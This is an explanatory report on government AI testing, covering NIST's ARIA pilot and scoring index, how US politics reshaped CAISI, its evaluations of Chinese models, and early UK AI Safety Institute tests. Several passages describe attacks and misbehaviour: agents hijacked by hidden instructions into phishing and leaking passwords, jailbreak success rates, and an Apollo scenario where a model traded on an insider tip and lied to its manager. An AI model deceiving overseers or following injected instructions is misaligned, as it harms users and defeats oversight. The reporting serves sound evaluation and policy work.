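
Before calibration, the annotators recorded 185 violations and 445 cases with no violation, and could not decide in another 111. A further 223 annotations skipped this question because of an earlier answer. Calibration in ARIA involves discussing difficult cases, and the design called for a formal review in which annotators settle disagreements by consensus. After calibration, the annotators recorded 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Violations fell from 29 percent to 18 percent of the cases they decided.

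That fall doesn't necessarily mean reviewers overturned a third of the violations, because the first set counts individual annotations, averaging almost two per conversation, and the calibrated set is far smaller. Even with training and reference material, annotators could not reach a verdict in 15 percent of the cases where they considered the question, although the rules concerned things like spoilers and allergies. Judging whether advice about a laboratory technique is dangerous, or whether a character reference is subtly sexist, would probably be harder.

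The annotations were also spread unevenly across categories. Under the design, annotators answered detailed questions about a conversation's content, style and dynamics only if somebody had found a violation in it. The risk questions therefore received 964 annotations, and the three detailed categories only 62, 65 and 100. This saved a lot of labour, but if the annotators followed the design, the detailed ratings describe only conversations in which somebody had found a violation. Annotators were also supposed to assess the usefulness of every conversation, but that category has only 391 annotations for 508 conversations.

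### From individual answers to one score

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. Robustness here means how well an application keeps working in different settings and for people with different expectations. The index runs from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. NIST arranges it as a tree, so a reader can trace the overall score back to individual answers.

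Starting at the bottom of the tree, NIST converts each answer to the 0–10 scale and combines all answers to the same question into an item score. For each testing level, it combines annotators' item scores into one figure and users' into another, then averages the two. Model testing has only an annotator figure, because no user took part. NIST uses the highest of the three level scores as the overall score. Greenberg and colleagues confirm this rule, and the published figures for all three example applications fit it.

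| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall score** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |

NIST warns readers not to compare the columns, because each covers a different application doing a different task. The index also had no measure of uncertainty yet, so readers can't tell whether a half-point gap reflects a real difference.

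Using the highest score as the overall score is cautious because a good result in one kind of test can't hide a bad result in another. It also means that each overall score comes from a single kind of test. Pathfinder's came from red teaming, TV Spoilers' from field testing, and Meal Planner's from the script.

### Eight prompts about hamburgers

In model testing, annotators scored the Meal Planner application 9.00 for basic functionality, 7.00 for response quality, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for another item on usefulness. The average of these five scores, 6.30, became the overall score because NIST used the highest of the three levels' scores. Averaging the three levels would have given 4.16.

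All eight prompts in the script were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The engineer asked for a vegetarian version, one for under $50, one for eight people, one for somebody with a nut allergy and one for somebody with coeliac disease. Another prompt asked for the food "the more raw, the better". The highest overall score among the pilot's examples therefore depended on how annotators judged responses to a few prompts about the same meal, and users of the application had no influence on it. Greenberg and colleagues warn that these high item scores came from small samples.

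The application did much worse with the script than with field testers. Users might have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application might have struggled with single automated prompts, or the script might have poorly imitated how people really plan meals.

The published scores are evidence against the first explanation, that users failed to notice mistakes. Annotators also read the field testers' conversations and found far fewer problems there than in the scripted ones. On the same five items, their scores averaged 2.84 for the field tests and 6.30 for the script. For basic functionality, the scores were 1.88 and 9.00. Annotators gave both sets of scores, so users' failure to notice mistakes can't explain the gap. The application even did better against red teamers who were trying to break it than with the script.

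The remaining possible causes are the script itself and the way the application handled it. Several prompts read like replies from the middle of a conversation, beginning with phrases such as "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant". An application that received one of them without the earlier messages could easily have misinterpreted it. A person who got a strange reply would rephrase the question, which a fixed script can't do. This is evidence for ARIA's basic idea that automated tests can misrepresent what happens in use. In this case, though, the automated test made the application look worse than people found it, and the rule of taking the highest level carried that result into the overall score.

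### What the users' answers contributed

The TV Spoilers score came from field testing, but testers' answers about spoilers did not affect it. NIST took the median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, of the scores from five questions in the testers' questionnaire. The application scored 5.00 for unhelpfulness, 5.00 for incompleteness, 5.00 for dissatisfaction, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0.00, the best possible result, for revealing spoilers. Three of the five values are 5.00, so the median would have been 5.00 whatever testers had answered about spoilers.

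The choice of the median also determined which level set the overall score. Using the average of the same five values, 3.33, would have reduced the field-testing score to 3.46. Red teaming, at 3.55, would then have been the highest level. The overall score would have dropped by 0.74 and come from different people, even though the applications behaved the same. Such problems can be expected in a pilot index, and Greenberg and colleagues describe formal validation as future work.

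The testers and annotators also seem to disagree about whether the application broke its rules. Annotators gave the same field tests a score of 3.26 for guardrail violations. Perhaps the testers missed some spoilers, since people who haven't seen a series may not recognise a hint about its ending. Or perhaps the application withheld too much, which annotators would also count as a violation. The testers' complaints that its answers were unhelpful and incomplete fit the second explanation better. The score combines revealing spoilers with withholding too much, although the two problems need opposite fixes.

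The three applications scored almost the same on some of the annotators' items. For superfluous information, they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field tests, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. Such close agreement is suspicious because they were different systems doing different tasks. All chatbots may pad their answers to much the same degree, but two annotators made only 65 annotations in this whole category, and the scores may reflect how they used the scale.

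NIST left out of the index field testers' answers about whether they trusted the application, whether they could rely on it and whether they expected to cook the meal or take the trip. These answers were among the most relevant because they were the closest the pilot came to measuring what people do with a chatbot's output, which was the reason for involving people. However, they recorded only intentions, which people often don't carry out.

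NIST had planned to score applications in the pilot on four qualities: safety, validity and reliability, accessibility and inclusiveness, and fairness with harmful bias managed. It scored only validity and reliability, and defined validity as how well the output met the requirements of its intended use. A forbidden ingredient, a leaked spoiler and a tedious answer therefore all counted as evidence about validity. The scenarios were originally linked separately to bias and dangerous biology, but the index has no score for either.

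NIST also decided which questions measured validity and reliability only after the testing was over, so it had to rely on the questions it had already asked instead of designing them to fit those measures. In future, it plans to match questions to measures at the design stage.

Despite these faults, the pilot produced some practical information. Greenberg and colleagues found that ratings were generally more favourable than unfavourable, and that unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and guardrail violations were recurring problems. Unlike a single accuracy figure, the tree structure lets a developer see which questions produced a bad score, and lets an outsider recalculate most of it and notice oddities like the median. NIST had also planned to release the anonymised conversations, which would let outsiders check the annotators' judgements, but they aren't among the documents listed on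 its web page *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*.

### Fewer people in the tests of 2026

ARIA's designers had expected later rounds to involve several thousand field testers. In July 2026, NIST instead announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a new programme that uses no human testers (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Nextgov). In the programme's road map, NIST requires the tests to "be fully automated". Outside specialists can contribute original datasets from their fields, and NIST hides the data from developers so that they can't train their models on it. The first three tasks test how well models analyse images for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

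The new programme sequesters its test data, which makes it much less likely that a model will score well by remembering answers to questions that leaked into its training data. ARIA's designers had also criticised this weakness in benchmarks. Their other criticism, that benchmarks ignore what people do with the output, still applies to the new programme. Human experts help to create the tests, but nobody observes a user reading a model's answer. The programme is also very new, and started with three tests and results from one model.

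In August, NIST published a draft of its TEVV-Athlon framework (AI 200-2). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows four stages to design an assessment for its own AI system. The system then goes through a series of "events" that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. NIST's announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes the goal as assessing real-world impact and outcomes, much as ARIA's designers did, but doesn't mention human testers. A field test could presumably be one of the events, but an organisation short of time might well prefer an automated one. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 6 October.

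NIST continued its work on ARIA in September 2026 by publishing a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation, according to its list of publications. The manual keeps more of the original approach than either of the summer's projects does, but an organisation that wants to use it will need its own testers and annotators. Schwartz and colleagues had described ARIA's annotation process as entirely manual and labour-intensive, and hoped to automate part of it once they had shown that it worked.

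## How did US politics change what the government measures?

NIST began the ARIA pilot under President Biden and published the results ten months into President Trump's second term. By then the new administration had changed much of what NIST and its AI centre were supposed to look for. Most of the 2025 changes concerned the meaning of bias, while the 2026 changes had more to do with cyberattacks, secrecy and White House control.

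### From fairness to "ideological bias"

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, saying it "imposes radical left-wing ideas" on the technology, The National reported. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, three days later. He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", whereas Biden had called for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for American leadership in AI, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

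Trump did not define ideological bias, so NIST had to decide what a neutral answer to a political question would look like before it could measure such bias. In a conventional bias audit, the auditor already knows the right answer in each case. The administration could fairly argue that the older research had a similar problem, since NIST's Generative AI Profile had acknowledged that people disagree about when a gap between groups becomes a harm.

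Vice President JD Vance took the same message to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the third in the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park. He told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and that AI had to stay free of ideological bias. The administration left US AI Safety Institute staff out of the summit, according to Biometric Update. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain had different objections, including that the text was weak on national security.

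In early March, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the institute's consortium of outside partners, which included companies, universities and non-profit groups. NIST had previously encouraged members to find and correct discriminatory behaviour in models, particularly related to gender, race, age and economic inequality. It now asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, according to Genevieve Smith (2025) in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*.

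The deletions removed the usual names for both fairness work, such as testing hiring tools for discrimination, and safety work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Safety researchers could easily use "security" instead, but fairness researchers had no comparable replacement, since "ideological bias" meant something else.

Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that calling fairness research ideological is itself a political position. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT in ten varieties of English. Its replies to other varieties showed 9 percent lower comprehension, 25 percent more demeaning content and 15 percent more condescension than its replies to standard American and British English. In another study, her team asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts. Women appeared in 16 percent of the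 pictures, although they hold 43.9 percent of those jobs in the United States.

The comprehension result is hard to dismiss as ideology, because a benefits chatbot that misunderstands speakers of Indian English is a worse product for them. An administration interested in competitiveness has its own reasons to want to know about such failures. The pictures of financial analysts are more open to argument, since people disagree about whether such images should match today's workforce, show equal numbers of men and women, or follow no rule.

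### A centre for "demonstrable risks"

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and changed its mandate. Its original subjects had included algorithmic discrimination and privacy. NIST (2025) described CAISI to an advisory committee as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The centre would stay inside NIST and work with the AI programmes of the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs ARIA.

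The centre's current mandate on NIST's website has six items, and none mentions discrimination or privacy. Three concern other countries. The centre assesses adversaries' AI systems and the state of international competition, looks for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in those systems, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The last task is odd for a measurement body, because the centre might have to report that an American model is dangerous and then argue abroad against rules for it.

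The mandate's focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, resembles NIST's 2024 decision to keep "speculative risks" out of the generative AI profile. This focus keeps the parts of catastrophic-risk evaluation that are easiest to test. Loss of control isn't among the examples, although "such as" would let the centre study it. NIST kept the same three examples when it changed "AI" to "SI" throughout the mandate in autumn 2026. By then AI agents had broken into real companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so at least some loss of control was demonstrable in the ordinary sense of the word.

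### What the AI Action Plan changed

The White House published the plan Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. Its section on free speech and "American values" recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also recommends that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias, and that the Commerce Department test Chinese models "for alignment with CCP [Chinese Communist Party] talking points and censorship", as quoted by the newsletter Lingua Sinica.

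The White House wanted NIST to stop mentioning misinformation in general and to start measuring one kind of it, foreign propaganda, in Chinese models. It treated the two differently because Trump had argued since his first day back in office that Biden's officials used the fight against misinformation as a pretext for censoring Americans, whereas foreign propaganda is a traditional national security concern. Testing for either is much the same, because the tester must judge whether an answer is false or misleading.

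NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026. Its main web page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still linked to the framework after an update on 30 September 2026. The page also listed a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure, so NIST was still building on the framework more than a year after the White House asked for the deletions. NIST could have revised the framework without announcing it, but it would have had little reason to hide a revision that the president's plan called for.

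The deletions would affect the generative AI profile more than the framework it is based on. NIST could cut the framework's heading on workforce diversity and a few phrases about the environment without changing how anyone tests a model. But in the profile, environmental impacts are one of the 12 risks, and about a third of the suggested actions concern information integrity. The White House did not list "harmful bias" for deletion, so even a full revision could keep fairness as one of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

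On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not favour what the order calls dogmas, such as DEI, and that its developer has not deliberately built in partisan judgements that users can't see. Trump's examples of bias included an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers.

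That complaint was reasonable, and it shows how the two ideas of bias can conflict. A developer who finds that a model draws nearly every chief executive as a white man may train it to vary the people it draws. If the correction applies to every prompt, the model will also misrepresent eighteenth-century American politicians. Testers can count both kinds of error, and a developer who checks for only one may make the other worse.

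The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance on the order relies largely on documents from the seller, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses, and on a way for users to report bad output. It sets no pass mark. For a proper test, a tester could ask a model to praise a Democratic senator and then a Republican one, repeat this with several hundred pairs of requests, and compare how often it refuses for each party. Winogender, the gender-bias benchmark that NIST recommended in the profile, uses the same paired design.

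According to NIST's list of the centre's news and publications, the centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI. Purchasing would be an obvious place to test neutrality, but the list contains no neutrality scores for American models.

### Testing Chinese models

The order to study Chinese models led to the centre's most detailed public evaluations. They cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). These companies publish their models' weights, so others can download the models, run them privately and retrain them.

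| Model | Published | What the centre measured | Political narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaking, adoption | Scored |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Capability, adoption | Scored |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Capability, cost | Not scored |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Not scored |
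| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | July 2026 | Cyberattack skills, cyber safeguards | Not scored |

For the first evaluation, the centre tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built privately with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more than the best DeepSeek model.

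The security results were more striking. In a hijacking attack, an attacker diverts an AI agent from the user's task by hiding an instruction in material the agent will read, such as an email. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The centre also tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. The same DeepSeek model then answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 percent.

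For the political part, the centre used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low, though, and an English speaker would seldom notice the difference. V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

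The gap between languages was larger for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in the DeepSeek evaluation, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones.

The narrative test is seriously limited as a measure of political bias because it covers only one government's claims, which American companies have no reason to train models to repeat. American models are therefore likely to score low whether or not they are neutral on American politics. A broader test would cover claims favoured by several governments, including the US government.

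A score for the original model may also be a poor guide to the products that people build from it. Later training can apparently remove the censorship, even though TechRepublic suggested that it was part of the model itself because it persisted when testers ran the weights on their own machines. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reported that researchers asked a DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The model replied that there was no evidence of them. A second model, which its developers had trained from the first, replied that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

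### Capability replaces propaganda

None of the centre's three evaluations from May to July 2026 scored political narratives. The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation mostly measured how far China lagged behind. The centre calculated this using item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

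The centre then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's lag at about eight months, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI said the estimates differed because it had used other benchmarks, some of them private. It said it had chosen them before seeing the results, which should reassure anyone worried that politics decided the choice of tests. The cost results also partly favoured China. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 NIST had listed higher costs among DeepSeek's shortcomings.

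The GLM-5.2 evaluation produced another result that did not fit the official account. The centre tried 31 public hijacking attacks on the model, using emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of those it selected for the final test succeeded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models, though automated attacks still broke it sooner than they broke the closed American models.

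GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the centre's ten tasks that involved building a working exploit without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The centre did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result does not show how useful they would be to an attacker.

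The centre tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK institute, and only on cyber skills. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the model attacked a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows only that Kimi K3 could attack small and poorly protected systems once somebody had given it a way in.

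The narrative scores of 2025 were harm-centred tests. They measured false information in ordinary use and compared results between languages, much as a bias audit compares groups. But the centre now looked for this harm only in models from a rival country, and only when it served that country's government. The hijacking tests also belong partly to the harm-centred tradition, because the immediate victim is the user whose password the agent gives away. The rest of the centre's testing combined catastrophic-risk evaluation with an economic comparison of two countries, and by mid-2026 it made up most of the work.

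### Did bias measurement disappear?

The Trump administration removed discrimination from the mandate of NIST's centre, and the centre's partners no longer have an agreement that encourages them to study it. People who say the administration ended bias measurement at NIST are right as far as the centre's instructions are concerned.

NIST's AI centre did less measuring under Biden than people tend to think. In late 2024, it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly with the UK institute. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and, for Anthropic's model, safeguards, but not discrimination. NIST's best-known measurements of bias came from another part of the agency, which reported in 2019 on how errors in face recognition varied by sex, age and race. ARIA's published index, which NIST completed under Trump, had no score for fairness, but the shortage of testers is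 enough to explain the gap.

So the administration mostly cancelled plans. Had the centre kept its original mandate, it might have tested chatbots for discrimination the way it later tested DeepSeek for propaganda. For example, it could have measured how a model treats Spanish speakers who ask about a mortgage, using methods like those that measure how a model treats Chinese speakers who ask about Tiananmen Square. It had the staff to write private question sets, compare languages and grade hundreds of free-form answers, and Smith's work on varieties of English shows that a similar design works for fairness.

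### Cyber tests behind closed doors

In 2026, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its research consortium, which became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It was founded in 2023 to support "safe and trustworthy AI". According to The National, NIST said the new name reflected the group's "newly expanded goals", which include innovation and adoption, and the need to carry out Trump's plan. The programme is still about testing, since the consortium was to continue some of its earlier work and have six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

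Trump made a larger change on 2 June, when he signed Executive Order 14409, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Under the order, national security agencies develop classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, receive the model.

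Biden's order also singled out the most powerful models, but it used a published computing threshold, made reporting compulsory and covered a wider list of dangers. Trump's process is voluntary and limited to cyber capabilities. Testing what a model can do is better in principle than counting computing operations, which is only a rough guide to danger, but outsiders cannot check the test.

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the lack of independent review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends government networks, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a faulty benchmark. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, since they already have secure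 facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

The White House finished a voluntary testing framework under the order in early August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration later declined to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

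There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. NIST hides data in its new automated tests to prevent that kind of training. But neither risk justifies hiding the subjects of the tests, the scoring rules or what happens when a model does badly. Without that information, readers can't judge whether the tests measure what officials say they measure.

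### What the centre stopped publishing

In June 2026, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about this in August. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*).

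NIST's website shows that this claim is too broad. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the centre was still working on it weeks after the reported instruction. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, and the centre later posted a page about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. NIST also lists practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation, which carry the centre's new name and so date from the autumn. The draft guide to uplift studies came out 16 days after the AP story, and NIST is accepting comments on it until 22 February 2027.

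Judging by NIST's list, the US government appears not to have published a report devoted to a leading American model since its joint tests with the UK institute in late 2024. If that is right, the June 2026 instruction did not end a regular series of such reports, though it may well have prevented a new one.

The centre still publishes some results for American models in comparisons. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. But the report's safeguard tests cover other American models, not Mythos Preview. The written findings on Kimi K3 give only an average for the strongest American models and don't name them. The centre therefore tells the public most about weaker models, although the stronger ones could do more damage. The AP story contrasted this with car safety, where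 the government crash-tests vehicles and shares the results with buyers.

### Closer to the White House

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the AP story. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and Arvind Raman, director of NIST since 30 June, was running it as well as NIST.

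That autumn, the president's renaming campaign changed the centre's name to CAISSI. The Pentagon's AI office also changed its name, and experts urged it to publish as much as it used to (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). In October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

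About a week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the president's science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, so White House involvement went back to roughly the month the first director was dismissed. In November, two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

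A White House official gave a practical explanation, blaming coordination problems with the Commerce Department and saying that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Some evidence supports this. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the centre tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then sat unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. The centre's formal distance from the White House did not get those results published. By contrast, the American and British testers published their results on Kimi K3 within a week, which the same writer saw as proof of what clear direction could achieve.

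Supporters of the move also told AP that it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money to the centre, which has only about $10 million a year. A director who can speak to the president's advisers has a better chance of delaying a dangerous release than one whose report is waiting for approval in another department.

Critics fear that officials could change or soften findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, and the centre's favourable findings on GLM-5.2 and the price of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that its staff could still publish inconvenient results in mid-2026. But those findings concerned Chinese companies. A poor result for an American company would test the staff's independence more, because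 the White House wants to promote American AI and would probably see the result first. If someone suppressed such a result, outsiders would have difficulty finding out, because the testing framework is secret and there are no recent reports on leading American models.

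## What did the UK institute test before and after its renaming?

On 14 February 2025, a few weeks before NIST deleted "AI fairness" from its partners' research agreement, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias. This was a retreat from its 2023 launch statement, which had listed "social harms like bias and misinformation" first among the risks the institute would explore. Whether it was also a retreat in practice depends on what the institute had been testing.

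### Four workstreams and a set of demonstrations

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) turned the four areas in its founding paper into workstreams on misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. Its misuse tests would focus on cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The societal impacts workstream would cover how AI affects its users and what they use it for. The autonomous systems workstream would cover models that might copy themselves, deceive people or build more capable models.

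The institute's chair, Hogarth (2024), gave social questions prominence in the progress report *AI Safety Institute*, calling the "sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems" the institute's first major project. But the new description of the societal impacts workstream no longer mentioned discrimination or privacy, which the founding paper had listed three months earlier.

The institute's first published results came from demonstrations at the Bletchley summit, which it cautioned were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not "robust evaluations research". To assess misuse, specialists at the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into tasks and compared a language model with experts on each one. They concluded that a model might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. This was expert judgement and not an uplift study, because they did not test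 novices working without a model. The institute also tested a series of models on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60 percent between 2021 and 2023.

Safeguards at the time were weak. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute used basic prompts to break one model's protections immediately. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and some harmful requests worked without any special technique.

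Outside groups supplied the demonstrations on autonomous systems. The research group METR told an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. In one attempt the agent researched the student accurately and drafted a persuasive email, but it couldn't finish setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research had a model manage a fictional company's share portfolio, put it under financial pressure and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70 percent of the time, and often lied to its manager about it afterwards. Because Apollo used a single invented scenario, the 70 percent figure is weak evidence of how often models would do this at work.

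### A diplomat or a historian

The institute ran two bias tests for the summit. One repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which showed that image generators produce stereotypes. The institute gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models and took the first 12 images from each, so the testers could not pick striking examples. Image quality had improved, but the stereotypes remained. When asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced mostly non-white faces.

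The institute designed the other test itself. Its researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, and had a language model act as a friend recommending a career. They then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time and a historian 4 percent. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13 percent of the time and historian 74 percent.

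The test is well designed in that it compares matched pairs, as the Winogender benchmark does. The researchers chose career advice because it could affect what a person earns. The gap is also hard to defend as sensible tailoring, since history isn't obviously a safer or better-paid choice for someone without family money. But the published evidence is thin. The institute gave percentages for one profile and did not name the model or say how many times it had asked, so readers can't tell whether the example was typical.

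The institute never published a follow-up on its blog. It wrote that it would build on the bias work by studying more realistic conversations, focusing particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. So its social research was already moving from discrimination to AI's influence on people a year before the renaming.

### The first full round of tests

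In May 2024 the institute published its first systematic results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which covers four subjects and five models identified only by colours.

| Subject | What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Solve 83 puzzles for school pupils, 12 for university students and 10 private ones | The best models solved over half of the school puzzles but struggled with the university ones |
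| Chemistry and biology | Answer over 600 private questions written by experts | Most models did about as well as people with PhD-level training |
| Autonomous agents | Complete software tasks that take an expert under an hour, or more than four hours | Two models completed 20–40 percent of the short tasks, and none completed a long one |
| Safeguards | Refuse harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak | One model answered 28 percent of a private set without a jailbreak; with one, every model tested answered almost every request within five attempts |

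A jailbreak can damage a model's answers so badly that they are useless to an attacker, so the safeguards testers also tried their attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects. Accuracy hardly fell, which suggests that the jailbroken answers to harmful questions were often correct too.

The institute reported no results on societal impacts in this round, only that it was researching how AI directly affects users. Its safeguards work still included some harm-centred testing, because the public set of harmful requests covered more than weapons, and the institute gave "illegal or toxic content" as an example of what a jailbreak could produce. But no test compared how models treated different groups of people.

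In September 2024 the institute published a study of whether people want AI systems to seem more human. Two months later it still listed "impacts on society" as a subject of its evaluation suites, but the reports on its joint tests with the US centre that winter included no section on those impacts.

### Grants for the systems around a model

The institute addressed social questions more directly by funding outside research on them. In October 2024 it opened a grants programme for "systemic AI safety", which concerns the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, the AI Safety Institute's announcement of the programme, acknowledged that the institute's work had until then focused on the models themselves.

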